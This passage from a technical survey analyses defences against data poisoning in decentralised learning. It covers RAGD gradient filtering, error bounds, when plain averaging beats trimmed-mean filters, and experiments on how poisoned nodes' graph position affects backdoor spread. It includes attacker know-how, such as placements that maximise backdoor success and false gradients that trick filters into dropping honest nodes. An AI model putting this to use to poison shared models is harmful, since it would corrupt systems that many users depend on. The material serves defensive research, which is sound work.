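RAGD also handles changed inputs. When node 5 held records with input 10 and label −200, its steep loss moved the minimiser under plain averaging to about −19.1. Under RAGD, node 5's gradient at the starting point of 0 is 2,000, so the filter drops it from the first iteration and the network converges to 2.5.

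### A poisoned hub and a poisoned leaf

Filtering gradients instead of models makes a large difference on a star. Let node 5 be the hub, with target −20, Metropolis weights and ε = 0.2. Each leaf compares its own gradient, which has weight 4/5, with the hub's, which has weight 1/5, and drops the hub's. The hub also drops its own gradient and uses the mean of the leaves' gradients, which points towards 2.5. With enough averaging, the common model therefore settles at about (0 + 0 + 0 + 10 + 2.5)/5 = 2.5.

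Under RAGD, the poisoned hub still passes each leaf's model to the others, whereas under Sundaram and Gharesifard's algorithm the leaves would ignore the hub's model.

A poisoned leaf is more dangerous. Suppose node 1 is the hub and node 5 is a poisoned leaf. Node 5 gives its own false gradient a weight of 4/5, so its filter drops the hub's honest gradient. The other nodes do not use node 5's gradient, but they average its model, and the network settles at about −1.5, compared with −2 under plain averaging. A more extreme target would move the result further, without limit. This network violates the second assumption, because a poisoned node gives itself more than half the weight. A designer who doesn't know which nodes are poisoned would have to choose a mixing matrix that keeps every node's own weight below one half.

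### How wrong the filtered gradient can be

Compare the filter's output with the weighted average the node would have computed from the original losses. Mao and colleagues prove that the two differ by at most

(2 + (3 − 4ε)/(1 − 2ε)²) · εκ

| ε | Bound |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61κ |
| 0.2 | 1.6κ |
| 0.3 | 4.0κ |
| 0.4 | 14.8κ |

The proof's worst case is that the filter drops an honest gradient while a poisoned one remains. Until this first happens, the filter has dropped only poisoned gradients, so the honest ones still have a weight of at least 1 − ε.

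1. The poisoned gradient in the most distant pair is at most κ/(1 − 2ε) from the nearest honest one. If it were further away, its weighted sum of distances would be the larger one, and the filter would drop it instead.
2. Honest gradients are within κ of one another, so this poisoned gradient is at most κ + κ/(1 − 2ε) from the honest one that the filter drops. No other remaining gradient is further from the dropped one, because the filter chose the most distant pair.
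3. Each poisoned node's original gradient was also within κ of the dropped one. A false gradient that survives therefore differs from the original by at most 2κ + κ/(1 − 2ε).
4. The surviving poisoned gradients have a weight of at most ε, out of a remaining total of at least 1 − 2ε. Multiplying the distance in step 3 by ε/(1 − 2ε) gives the second term of the bound.
5. The dropped gradients have a total weight of at most 2ε, and their absence adds an error of at most 2εκ.

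In the five-node network, the bound is 16.2. The most damaging false target lies just above −10, where the filter still drops node 4. The filtered gradient is then almost x + 2.5, while the clean gradient is x − 4, so the actual error stays just below 6.5.

Some error is unavoidable here too. With four honest targets of 0 and κ = 10, the clean minimiser could be anywhere from −2 to 2, so no method could guarantee an error below εκ = 2. RAGD's bound is about five times this minimum for small ε and eight times at ε = 0.2. Mao and colleagues note that the error of many methods for estimating a mean from corrupted data grows with √ε instead of ε. They attribute the difference to their assumption that no two honest gradients are more than κ apart, whereas the other methods usually deal with random data.

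The bound weakens quickly as ε approaches 1/2. An honest node that used only its own gradient would be at most κ from the clean average, which is a stronger guarantee than the filter's once ε exceeds about 0.15. The whole network couldn't do this, however, because the poisoned nodes would then follow their own false gradients.

### Convergence to a ball around the clean minimiser

The main theorem turns this gradient error into a distance between models. Suppose that the clean objective is μ-strongly convex, that its gradient changes no faster than a rate L, and that the step size is 1/L. Write C for the filter's bound divided by κ, so that C = 1.6 at ε = 0.2. The nodes also choose a tolerance r and average often enough to keep any two models within r of each other. As r becomes small, every node's model then converges to a ball around the clean minimiser with radius

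Cκ/((1 − β)L), where β = √(1 − μ/L)

The remaining distance shrinks by at least a factor of β in each iteration. The denominator lies between μ/2 and μ, so the radius is between Cκ/μ and 2Cκ/μ. (The printed theorem uses a smaller constant because it omits the 2εκ error from step 5, which the formula here includes.) A larger r widens the ball, partly because the nodes then compute their gradients at different points.

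If the clean objective satisfies only the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, the theorem bounds the distance to the nearest minimiser, and the radius is Cκ/μ.

Mao and colleagues contrast this result with guarantees that only place the model somewhere among the local minimisers. The ball is a tighter guarantee when ε is small enough, but it can also be looser. In the five-node network with ε = 0.2, the ball extends from about −12 to 20, while the honest minimisers lie between 0 and 10.

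The number of averaging rounds needed depends on the graph and on the logarithm of κ/r. When all five nodes are neighbours with equal weights, one round produces exact agreement. On the star with Metropolis weights, disagreement shrinks by only a fifth per round. For r = 0.05, the formula in the proof then requires about 30 rounds before each gradient step.

### A test with random gradients

Mao and colleagues tested RAGD on 12,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1. They kept 2,000 for testing and divided the rest among 20 nodes, giving each node 500. The nodes trained a logistic regression model over a randomly generated network, with ten rounds of averaging before each gradient step.

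The attack replaced the gradients from two nodes with random noise. Accuracy was above 98% with no attack and about 60% under attack without protection. With RAGD, accuracy under attack rose quickly during the first 50 iterations and stabilised at around 95% after about 400.

This attack falsified messages, whereas the article's introduction describes an experiment in which the adversary alters the data sets at three nodes. The theorem still covers false gradients from otherwise obedient nodes, because the filter's bound holds for any gradient values. But the filter can probably remove random noise easily, since noise is unlikely to resemble the gradients of 18 honest nodes. An adversary could choose false data whose gradients lie closer to the honest ones, as with the target of −9 above, so that the filter drops an honest node instead.

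The published plot shows one typical run and does not compare RAGD with any other robust rule, so it is unclear how much accuracy a network gains by assuming that its nodes are obedient. The setting also does not quite match the theorem, which assumes strong convexity. Mao and colleagues state that logistic regression satisfies this assumption, but without a penalty on the parameters, the loss does not change with the weights of any pixel that is blank in every image.

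### If a node stops obeying

The inner loop has no protection against a false model. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that under plain averaging with shrinking steps, a single node that never changes its model can pull all the others to its value. In the fully connected five-node network, suppose node 5 sends 100 as its model in every averaging round. Each round moves the honest nodes a fifth of the remaining distance to 100, so ten rounds take them 89% of the way. The filtered gradient step moves them back, but the next inner loop pulls them towards 100 again. Extra averaging keeps obedient nodes together, but it also makes this attack stronger.

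With a server, the same filter can withstand Byzantine participants. The server keeps the only copy of the model, collects a gradient from each participant, filters the gradients and updates the model itself. Participants' models are never averaged, so a Byzantine participant can interfere only by sending a false gradient. Without a server, something else has to make the nodes follow the protocol, such as software that the attacker cannot modify.

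### Choosing ε and estimating κ

The nodes have to set ε before training, and overestimates and underestimates both harm the result. In the fully connected network with node 5 at −20, a filter with ε = 0.1 drops node 5's gradient and then restores it because its weight of 0.2 is above ε. The result is −2, the same as under plain averaging. With ε = 0.3, dropping node 5 does not remove enough weight, so the filter also drops node 4 and the network ends at 0. The choice of ε matters this much because each node holds a fifth of the weight. With many neighbours of small weight, a slight overestimate would remove only a little more honest data.

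An overestimate also does harm when nobody attacks, as the last column of the table of targets shows. RAGD becomes ordinary decentralised gradient descent when ε = 0, but a designer who expects attacks will choose a positive ε.

The filter runs without κ, but the designer needs κ to choose the number of averaging rounds and to bound the final error. Nobody can measure κ reliably after an attack, because it also covers the poisoned nodes' original losses. The designer would have to estimate it from earlier data or from knowledge of how much the participants can differ.

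Whether filtering is worthwhile also depends on κ. In a fully connected network with equal weights and a fraction ε of poisoned nodes, plain averaging shifts the clean gradient by at most ε times the largest change the attack makes to any poisoned node's gradient. RAGD's bound is always more than 5εκ, so plain averaging has the better guarantee if the attacker can change each poisoned node's gradient by at most 5κ.

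## When plain averaging beats filtering under label poisoning

Suppose an attacker relabels node 5's records so its target drops from 10 to 0. All five nodes are neighbours, the honest targets are still 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the honest minimiser is still 2.5. Plain averaging converges to 2, and a trimmed mean with f = 1 converges to 0. Averaging therefore misses the honest minimiser by only 0.5, while trimming misses it by 2.5 because node 4 now has the highest value in every round and every node drops it. The excess loss on the honest objective is 0.125 with averaging and 3.125 with trimming.

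Node 5's false gradient is 2.5 away from the honest mean, while node 4's honest gradient is 7.5 away. So A is 2.5 and ξ is 7.5, and a filter that removes the most distant gradient removes an honest one.

Averaging ends closer to the honest minimiser if node 5's false target is between −10 and about 5.6, and trimming ends closer otherwise. Averaging ends closer to the clean minimiser of 4 if the target is between −10 and about 13.3, which includes every label that the range check from 0 to 10 would accept.

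### Why false labels have a limited effect

The bound on A mentioned earlier for softmax regression follows directly from the gradient. For a record with input u and label b, the gradient with respect to the parameters of class k is

(p_k − 1)·u if k = b, and p_k·u otherwise

where p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k. The factor in front of u is always between −1 and 1, whichever label the attacker chooses.

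Now average over a node's records. If all inputs are non-negative, as pixel values are, each class's part of the gradient is at most as long as the node's average input ū. With K classes, the whole gradient has length at most √K·‖ū‖. The distance between two such gradients is at most the sum of their lengths, so

A ≤ 2√K · (length of the longest average input at any node)

The same argument gives the same bound for ξ, with the longest average input taken over honest nodes only. Two upper bounds do not establish that A and ξ are similar, so Peng and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on networks with a server, also derive a lower bound on ξ for an extreme case. If each honest node holds a single class and no two hold the same one, then

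ξ ≥ (1 − 1/R)(1 − 1/K) · (length of the longest average input at an honest node)

where R is the number of honest nodes. With nine honest nodes and ten digits, the factor in front is 0.8. If average inputs are about equally long at all nodes, A can then be at most about eight times ξ. In the researchers' measurements, the two were much closer than that.

A node that holds only 3s and labels them all as 6s has a gradient much like that of a node that holds only real 6s. Its gradient moves the model in the wrong direction, but is about as large as any honest node's. When honest nodes all hold the same mixture of digits, their gradients are nearly identical, so the poisoned one stands out.

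### Errors with a server

The 2024 theorems cover training in which each participant computes its gradients on one random record at a time and sends the server a running average of them. After long training, the average squared length of the honest gradient is at most of the order of

- δ²A² if the server takes the plain mean;
- ρ²ξ² if it uses a robust rule, where ρ bounds the rule's error relative to the distance of the furthest honest message from the honest mean.

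Both expressions have the same constant, 15, in the full theorems, so we can compare δA with ρξ directly. Peng and colleagues also prove that no rule can have a ρ below δ/(1 − 2δ) when at most a third of the participants are poisoned. Averaging therefore has a better guarantee than every robust rule if

A < ξ/(1 − 2δ)

In the five-node network, the right-hand side is 7.5/0.6 = 12.5. A false target of −10 makes A equal to 12.5, and trimming does better than averaging for false targets below −10.

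A matching lower bound applies to any algorithm whose output does not depend on which participants are honest. Its proof again compares two cases that look the same to the algorithm. In the first, all honest participants hold label 1 and the poisoned ones hold label 2. In the second, the poisoned participants have exchanged labels with an equal number of honest ones. This changes the honest gradient by δ·min(A, ξ), so in at least one case the squared error is at least of the order of

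δ² · min(A², ξ²)

This agrees with the bound of order δζ² from the section on recoverable objectives. When a small fraction δ of the honest nodes differ from the rest by a distance D, ζ² is about δD² and ξ is about D, so both bounds are of order δ²D².

When A is at most of the same order as ξ, the rules compare as follows. The last two columns evaluate each expression without its constants:

| Rule | Order of the squared error | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.3 |
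|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | δ²ξ² | 0.01ξ² | 0.09ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016ξ² | 0.56ξ² |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.02ξ² | 9ξ² |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 0.1ξ² | 0.3ξ² |
| Lower bound | δ²ξ² | 0.01ξ² | 0.09ξ² |

The mean's learning error has the best possible order for every δ. With few poisoned participants, the trimmed mean and FABA match that order, so the difference lies in the constants, which also favour the mean. For a model with many parameters, the bound Peng and colleagues prove for the trimmed mean contains a further factor equal to the number of honest participants. Their comparison omits this factor.

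If A is much larger than ξ, the lower bound is still δ²ξ², but the mean's error can reach δ²A². In the spam example, the honest nodes have identical losses, so ξ is zero. A trimmed mean recovers the honest log-odds of 2.20 exactly, while averaging gives 1.45.

### How much accuracy each rule loses

Peng and colleagues trained small neural networks on MNIST with ten participants, one of them poisoned. The poisoned participant changed label b to 9 − b, so a 3 became a 6, with a probability that varied from 0 to 1. A parameter β set how the researchers divided the digits, and a smaller β gave each participant a less varied set. They also tested LFighter, a defence made for label flipping, which groups similar gradients into clusters and discards the smaller and denser one. These are some of the test accuracies, in per cent:

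| β | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | None | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.03 | All | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | 60% | 93.6 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
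| 0.01 | All | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

The two rows without flipped labels isolate the accuracy lost to the defence itself. At β = 0.01, the trimmed mean scores 14.5 percentage points lower than averaging, even without an attack. Flipping every label at one participant lowers averaging's accuracy by only 9.5 points. FABA's 86.8% is close to the expected accuracy of a model that had learned nine of the ten digits, which is consistent with FABA discarding an honest participant's messages.

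At β = 0.01, the mean was the best rule for every share of flipped labels. Filters did best when the data were moderately different (β = 0.1) and the attacker flipped every label. FABA and LFighter both reached about 94% accuracy in that case, some 11 points more than the mean. When the data were similar, the choice of rule hardly mattered for these networks. But for softmax regression with evenly divided data, the mean was clearly worse than the filters.

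A designer who doesn't know β or the strength of the attack might choose the rule with the smallest worst-case disadvantage. Across the experiment's 36 combinations, the mean was at most 11.2 points behind the best rule and LFighter at most 9.6. By this measure, LFighter was slightly safer than the mean, and both were much safer than the trimmed mean and FABA.

The theorems concern the honest objective, whereas test accuracy corresponds more closely to the clean objective because the test set contains all ten digits. If each participant holds every example of a single digit, a perfect filter would remove the poisoned participant and minimise the honest objective, but the resulting model would be trained without any examples of that participant's digit. Each honest participant that a filter removes by mistake removes another digit from the training data.

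### The error of averaging does not depend on the graph

Peng and colleagues (2026) extend the result to networks without a server, where the nodes average with a doubly stochastic mixing matrix. The average squared honest gradient again falls to the order of δ²A², on any connected graph and wherever the poisoned nodes are in it. The proof combines two facts from earlier sections. The mean of all models moves along the average of the nodes' gradients, and when those gradients are all evaluated at the same model, their average is within δA of the honest gradient. The nodes' models differ from their mean, which adds an error whose square shrinks in proportion to 1/T if the nodes train for T rounds with a step size of 1/√T.

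The graph affects only the part of the error that shrinks during training, so it determines how long training takes but not the error that remains. For losses whose gradients change at a rate of at most 1, the theorem requires about 400 rounds on the five-node star with Metropolis weights, and about 21,000 on a line of ten nodes.

Independence from the graph also relies on the columns of the mixing matrix summing to one. In a fan graph, for example, a hub is linked to nine other nodes that form a line. With Metropolis weights, a poisoned hub has an effective weight of 1/10. If each node instead gives equal weight to its own model and its neighbours' models, the hub's effective weight rises to 10/44, or 23%, and this weight replaces δ in the bound.

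### Why filters depend on local neighbourhoods

Filters act on what each node receives, so their error depends on δ_max, the largest share of poisoned nodes in any honest neighbourhood. Peng and colleagues prove this for majority-dominant rules, which return exactly the honest model whenever more than half of the models a node considers are honest and identical. The trimmed mean, FABA and a slightly modified version of IOS qualify, but ClippedGossip and centred clipping do not, because their output shifts slightly towards outlying models.

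The proof uses a network of eight nodes, four honest and four poisoned. The honest nodes are all linked to one another, and each is also linked to two poisoned nodes. Each poisoned node is linked to two honest nodes and no poisoned ones.

Suppose that the honest nodes hold label 1 and the poisoned nodes label 2. Counting its own model, each honest node then has four models trained on label 1 and two on label 2. Suppose instead that two honest nodes, which share no poisoned neighbour, hold label 2 while the other six nodes hold label 1. Each honest node still has four models trained on one label and two on the other. The poisoned nodes' counts do not change either.

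A majority-dominant rule therefore trains the same model in both situations, one that fits only label 1. That model is correct if all honest nodes hold label 1 but wrong if half of them hold label 2. The squared error is at least of the order of δ_max²·min(A², ξ²). When the data differ strongly and the honest nodes are well connected, IOS achieves this order, so Peng and colleagues compare δ_max²ξ² for the best majority-dominant rule with δ²ξ² for averaging.

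Plain averaging and filtering have the same worst-case error in the eight-node network, so the network itself gives averaging no advantage. Half of the nodes are poisoned, but they make up only a third of each honest node's neighbourhood.

### Graphs that favour averaging

Averaging has the better bound when δ is smaller than δ_max and A is of the same order as ξ. If only one node is poisoned, δ cannot exceed δ_max, because no neighbourhood is larger than the whole network. With many poisoned nodes, δ can exceed δ_max. If the ten outer nodes of the 40-node network described earlier are poisoned, each core node has only one poisoned neighbour, so trimming recovers the honest minimiser of 0, while averaging gives 2.5.

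Filtering can also fail when the poisoned node is the only link between groups of honest nodes. Suppose the five nodes form a line in the order 1, 2, 5, 3, 4, and node 5 has the false target 0. A perfect filter that removed only node 5's model would split the honest nodes into two pairs. Nodes 1 and 2 would converge to 0, and nodes 3 and 4 to 5, so each would end up 2.5 from the honest minimiser. With averaging and small steps, every node ends near 2, about 0.5 from the honest minimiser, because node 5 still connects the two pairs and the benefit of that connection outweighs the harm from its labels.

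On sparse graphs, the theory for robust rules may not apply even if the honest nodes remain connected, because it requires good connections among them (λ below 1) and a small ρ. When the hub of a fan is poisoned, the honest nodes form a line and δ_max is 1/3, since each end of the line has a neighbourhood of three. On the ten-node fan, λ is above 1 for all five robust rules that Peng and colleagues analyse. The rules therefore have no guarantee there, although they may still work.

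### Experiments on three graphs

Peng and colleagues tested these situations with ten nodes, one of them poisoned. The poisoned node reversed the order of its labels, as in the experiments with a server. The three graphs were:

- a well-connected "two-castle" graph, with δ = 1/10 and δ_max = 1/9;
- a line in which the poisoned node separated the honest nodes;
- a fan with a poisoned hub.

The researchers trained softmax regression on MNIST and a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. They divided the data among the nodes evenly, moderately unevenly, or so that no two nodes shared a class, which left each node with one MNIST digit or ten CIFAR-100 classes. Besides the rules already described, they tested RFA, which is based on the geometric median.

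| Graph | Similar data | Moderately different data | No shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-castle | All rules close to the result without an attack | FABA and IOS best | Averaging among the best; most filters less accurate |
| Line | All rules close to the result without an attack | All rules less accurate | Averaging best; trimmed mean, FABA, IOS, RFA and LFighter much less accurate |
| Fan | Filters such as IOS ahead of averaging | Filters begin to lose accuracy | Averaging best; trimmed mean, FABA and IOS much less accurate |

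When nodes on the line had similar data, separating them did little harm, because each could learn all the classes from its own records. When nodes shared no classes, a filter that cut off the poisoned node also cut off the classes held by nodes on the other side of it. LFighter, the safest choice in the earlier experiment with a server, was among the rules that failed here.

The results on the line and the fan support the theory more strongly than those on the two-castle graph. On the two-castle graph, with rates of 1/10 and 1/9, the two theoretical errors differ by a factor of only 1.23, which the unspecified constants could easily outweigh. Averaging did well there because the measured A and ξ were similar, while the small difference between δ and δ_max probably explains little.

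Larger experiments on the two-castle graph were also less decisive. With a ResNet-34 trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger photo dataset, averaging did worse than the filters when the nodes' data were similar or moderately different. When nodes shared no classes, averaging came a close second to RFA. It stayed among the top three rules when the researchers poisoned two or three nodes out of ten, or one out of 20 or 30.

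These results help to explain why plain averaging beat the trimmed mean and the median under flipped labels in the BALANCE experiments.

### When the result no longer applies

The advantage of averaging depends on attackers being able to do only limited damage by changing labels. If labels can be arbitrarily large numbers, or the attacker can also change the inputs, A is unbounded. In the BALANCE experiments on MNIST, plain averaging withstood flipped labels but not corrupted features.

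The result therefore suits systems in which the attacker controls the labels but not the inputs. Peng and colleagues give the example of users who mark spam as legitimate in an organisation's email system. These users choose the labels, but other people send the emails. If users could also send themselves invented emails, they would control the inputs too, and the bound would hold only if the software limited the size of those inputs.

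Even where A is bounded, a designer needs to know how it compares with ξ. The input range gives an upper limit on A before training starts. Estimating ξ is harder because the nodes cannot tell which gradients are honest, and a poisoned gradient can make the honest data look more varied than they are. How the data arose may be a better guide. Averaging is a reasonable choice for clinics that each treat a different disease, but a filter is likely to do better for phones whose users receive similar email.

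The guarantee also concerns the honest gradient, which can be small while the model makes serious mistakes on a few inputs. Peng and colleagues mainly consider attackers who want to worsen the model's general performance. An attacker who wants the model to misclassify one class, as with a backdoor, may need to influence only a small share of the objective, and the damage would barely show in average accuracy.

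The theory for networks without a server also assumes that each node computes its gradient on all its records in every round. A tight bound for gradients computed on small random batches would probably require techniques to reduce the noise, and nobody has yet proved one for this setting. The neural networks trained on CIFAR-100 used batches of 32 images and followed the same pattern as softmax regression, so noise of this size did not reverse the result in those experiments.

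Averaging offers no protection if a node stops following the protocol. The proof assumes that each poisoned node's gradient is counted once, with a weight of 1/n, and that the node averages its neighbours' models correctly. A Byzantine node can violate both assumptions. On the line, for example, the node that connects the two sides could send a different false model to each.

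## What experiments show about the number and position of poisoned nodes

When nodes average with a doubly stochastic matrix, the bound that Peng and colleagues prove for false labels is the same wherever the poisoned nodes are. Yet in most experiments that move attackers around a graph, the damage depends on their position, in one case by a factor of more than three. The bound is an upper limit, so poisoned nodes can do less harm in some positions than in others. It also describes the damage that remains after long training with small steps, when all nodes follow the protocol and have equal weight. Nearly every experiment departs from at least one of these conditions.

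### More poisoned nodes

Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, simulated 100 vehicles learning to recognise malicious radio messages. Of these, 94 had data. The vehicles averaged their models with those of their current neighbours, without any defence, and the links changed as they moved. The researchers flipped labels at the vehicles that had done best when training alone. These are the accuracies, in per cent, across all vehicles:

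| Poisoned vehicles | Half of labels flipped, average | All labels flipped, average | All labels flipped, worst vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 80.0 | 70.4 |
| 25 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 64.8 |
| 47 | 73.1 | 66.2 | 41.9 |
| 70 | 71.7 | 53.1 | 31.5 |

Vehicles that trained alone on unpoisoned data averaged 68.1% accuracy. With two classes, flipping half of the labels has the same effect as the coin-flip labels described earlier, so the poisoned data mostly dilute the honest signal. The network still did better than isolated vehicles when 70 vehicles had half their labels flipped. When all labels are flipped, the poisoned gradients consistently favour the wrong answer. If all 94 vehicles had equal weight and converged to one model, false labels at 70 of them should have pushed accuracy far below 50%. The average of 53.1% suggests that the vehicles never reached a common model.

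Demir and colleagues also chose which vehicles to poison by their connections. With 25 vehicles poisoned and all their labels flipped, average accuracy was 72.0% when the poisoned vehicles were those with the most neighbours and 70.1% when they were in the largest connected groups. With 70 poisoned, every method of selection gave between 53% and 55%. Position can hardly matter with so many poisoned, because any two sets of 70 vehicles out of 94 have at least 46 in common. They did not test random selection for comparison.

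The number of poisoned nodes can matter more than the number of false records. Sabella, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data*, replaced 90% of the 9s in MNIST with generated images that looked like 4s but kept the label 9. They either spread these images over the 45 best-connected nodes of a 50-node network or gave them all to the main hub. The graph was scale-free, meaning that a few hubs have many neighbours and most nodes have very few. The nodes used plain averaging for up to 1,000 rounds. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many of a class's images the model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class (1 is perfect):

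| Location of the false 9s | 4s, clean data | 4s, false data | 9s, clean data | 9s, false data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nodes | 0.989 | 0.640 | 0.982 | 0.758 |
| Main hub only | 0.986 | 0.927 | 0.976 | 0.886 |

Overall accuracy fell by at most ten percentage points, since the eight digits other than 4 and 9 were barely affected. Accuracy fell more on 4s than on 9s, even though none of the 4s had been altered.

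In Sabella and colleagues' experiments, each node weighted the models it received by number of records, and the hub held about six times as many records as any other node. By the formula for effective weights, a hub with ten neighbours would have about a third of the total weight. This does not support their conclusion that averaging stops any one node, however central, from having disproportionate influence. However, the formula assumes small steps, and these nodes trained for up to five passes over their own data between exchanges. This probably gave honest nodes time to relearn the 4s in their own data. The network may also have learned to distinguish generated images from scanned ones.

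### Position changes how fast poison spreads

The five-node star with Metropolis weights shows why position matters even when every node has the same effective weight. If false data add 1 to the hub's model, one round of averaging leaves a change of 0.2 at every node. If they add 1 to a leaf's model, one round leaves 0.8 at that leaf and 0.2 at the hub, and the other leaves are unchanged. Both changes eventually become 0.2 at every node, but the leaf's takes longer.

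Poisoned data add a new error in every round. Ignoring any correction from honest training, the errors that have reached the average honest node add up as follows:

| Rounds | Poisoned hub | Poisoned leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 6.00 | 5.25 |
| 300 | 60.00 | 59.25 |

The gap never exceeds 0.75. It is large compared with the total after three rounds and negligible after 300.

Gabrielli and Tolomei turn this sum into a score for any set of compromised nodes. Write W^t for the mixing matrix multiplied by itself t times. Its entry for nodes i and j is the share of a change at node j that node i has after t rounds. With H the set of honest nodes and P the set of compromised ones, the score after T rounds is

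(1/|H|) · Σ (W^t)_ij, summed over t = 1, …, T, i in H and j in P

Because the columns sum to one, five compromised nodes always have a total influence of 5 in each round. Their position only determines how much of it reaches honest nodes instead of staying with the attackers. In a network of 50 nodes, the score after 30 rounds would be 3 if every change spread evenly at once, and it cannot exceed 30 × 5/45, or about 3.3. It can be much lower if the attackers are poorly placed, for instance so close together that they mainly influence one another.

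Gabrielli and Tolomei tested this with 50 nodes, five of them compromised, on six kinds of sparse graph. They divided MNIST evenly among the nodes, which trained small neural networks for 30 rounds with Metropolis weights and no defence. In the test closest to data poisoning, the compromised nodes held a backdoor: a fifth of their images carried a white square and the label 0. They ignored one another's models but otherwise trained normally. The table shows the percentage of triggered test images that honest nodes classified as 0:

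| Graph | Random nodes | Most neighbours | Far apart | Highest score found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of tightly knit groups | 38.6 | 37.0 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Dragonfly (groups with more links between them) | 41.4 | 39.1 | 46.0 | 45.3 |
| Scale-free | 19.7 | 49.6 | 34.3 | 59.5 |
| Uneven communities | 27.2 | 56.0 | 29.7 | 64.7 |
| Core and periphery | 17.0 | 50.4 | 31.9 | 60.6 |
| Random points linked by distance | 32.3 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 48.9 |

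Each figure is an average of only five runs, with 95% margins of up to 23 points either way, but the overall pattern is clear. Placing attackers at hubs works well on graphs with pronounced hubs, and spreading them out works well on graphs made of similar groups. With Metropolis weights, a hub with d neighbours keeps only 1/(d + 1) of its own model if none of them has more neighbours. The hub has no extra weight in the long run, but its errors reach other nodes quickly.

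In another test, the compromised nodes sent models shifted in a fixed direction. Averaged over the six graphs, random placement lowered accuracy by about 16 points and the best-scoring placement by 21. Position therefore mattered less for this attack than for the backdoor, which training at honest nodes can weaken as it spreads through the network.

A fixed step size makes position matter however long training runs, so limited training time is only part of the explanation. In the earlier star example, suppose the step size is 0.1, the honest targets are 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the false target is −20. The honest nodes' mean settles at −2 if the hub is poisoned, but at −0.75 if a leaf is poisoned and the hub's target is 0. The mean of all five models is −2 in both cases, but the poisoned leaf's own model is at −7 and accounts for much of the shift. With a step size of 0.01, the honest mean with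 a poisoned leaf is −1.83, much closer to −2. The proof by Peng and colleagues removes this difference by using smaller steps for longer training runs. In Gabrielli and Tolomei's experiments, each node instead made a full pass over its data in every round.

### Hubs that have more weight

Many networks do not use doubly stochastic weights, and their hubs can keep their advantage however long training lasts. This probably contributes to the results in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* (Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues, 2024). In gossip learning, a node sends its model, or part of it, to one neighbour at a time instead of exchanging models with all its neighbours in every round. The tested method does not guarantee equal effective weights. Nodes send some messages in response to those they receive, so a well-connected node is likely to send more.

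Pham and colleagues simulated networks of 100 and 150 nodes with no defence against poisoning, using five types of graph and poisoning up to 30% of the nodes. Each node trained a logistic regression model on 250 MNIST images, with all digits about equally common. The poisoned nodes added a small trigger to a fifth of their images and labelled those images 0.

Four of the graph types gave similar results when the poisoned nodes were placed randomly. When nodes sent their models in many small parts, accuracy on clean images stayed close to normal, and honest nodes classified 10% to 20% of triggered images as 0, which is 10 to 20 times the rate without an attack. Nodes that sent whole models were much more vulnerable.

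Poisoning the nodes with the most neighbours, rather than random nodes, raised the backdoor's success rate by only about one percentage point on a small-world graph, where most nodes have similar numbers of neighbours. On a graph with a few very large hubs, it raised the success rate by 48 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 38 points. The 45 poisoned nodes, out of 150, included most of the hubs on that graph, so many honest nodes could exchange models only through poisoned ones.

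Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, also found scale-free graphs to be the most vulnerable. They used networks of 60 nodes and four image data sets, mostly of digits and clothing. Compromising three nodes (5%) was enough to plant a backdoor without reducing ordinary accuracy. The attackers also enlarged their updates before sending them, which goes beyond data poisoning. Nodes in the scale-free graph had 19 neighbours on average, against 12 in the small-world graph and between five and six in the random one, so density may explain part of what the researchers attribute to hubs. A defence that set separate size limits for a node's own updates and its neighbours' updates prevented the backdoor without lowering accuracy.

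### Attackers that ignore incoming models

Equal influence also depends on poisoned nodes averaging the models they receive. Suppose all five nodes are neighbours, with weights of 1/5 and a step size of 0.1. If node 5 has a target of −20 and follows the protocol, the honest nodes' mean settles at −2. If node 5 ignores incoming models and trains alone, it stays at −20, and the honest mean settles at about −13.6, or about −19.1 with a step size of 0.01. Node 5 then has all the effective weight. The honest nodes stay short of −20 only because they keep training, and how far short depends on how closely they are connected to node 5.

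This was the setting for Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*. Their attackers trained on inputs altered to raise the loss, and ignored their neighbours' models. Honest nodes used gradient tracking, which would have reached the minimiser of the unweighted objective if everyone had followed the protocol. There was no defence. The researchers compared four ways of placing the attackers:

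- at random;
- at the nodes with the highest eigenvector centrality, a measure that rates a node highly if its neighbours are also central;
- far apart, using a method called MaxSpAN-FL;
- far apart, with each attacker then sometimes moving to a more central neighbour.

The main tests used 25 nodes, five of them attackers, and clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. When all nodes had similar data, honest nodes ended with these average accuracies on two types of graph:

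| Placement | Nodes linked by physical distance | Scale-free graph |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4% | 21.1% |
| Most central | 34.3% | 19.3% |
| Far apart | 20.6% | between 20.4% and 21.1% |
| Far apart, then towards the centre | 19.9% | 20.4% |

Choosing central nodes failed on the first graph because central nodes tend to be close together there. The final gap between random and spread-out attackers was at most 1.5 points. Spread-out attackers mostly caused the same damage sooner. They brought accuracy to its lowest point by about round 60, and random attackers had not brought it that low by round 100. On random graphs without strong hubs, all placements did similar harm. When each node in these graphs held seven of the ten classes, accuracy was 49.0% without an attack and 28.4% with the fourth placement.

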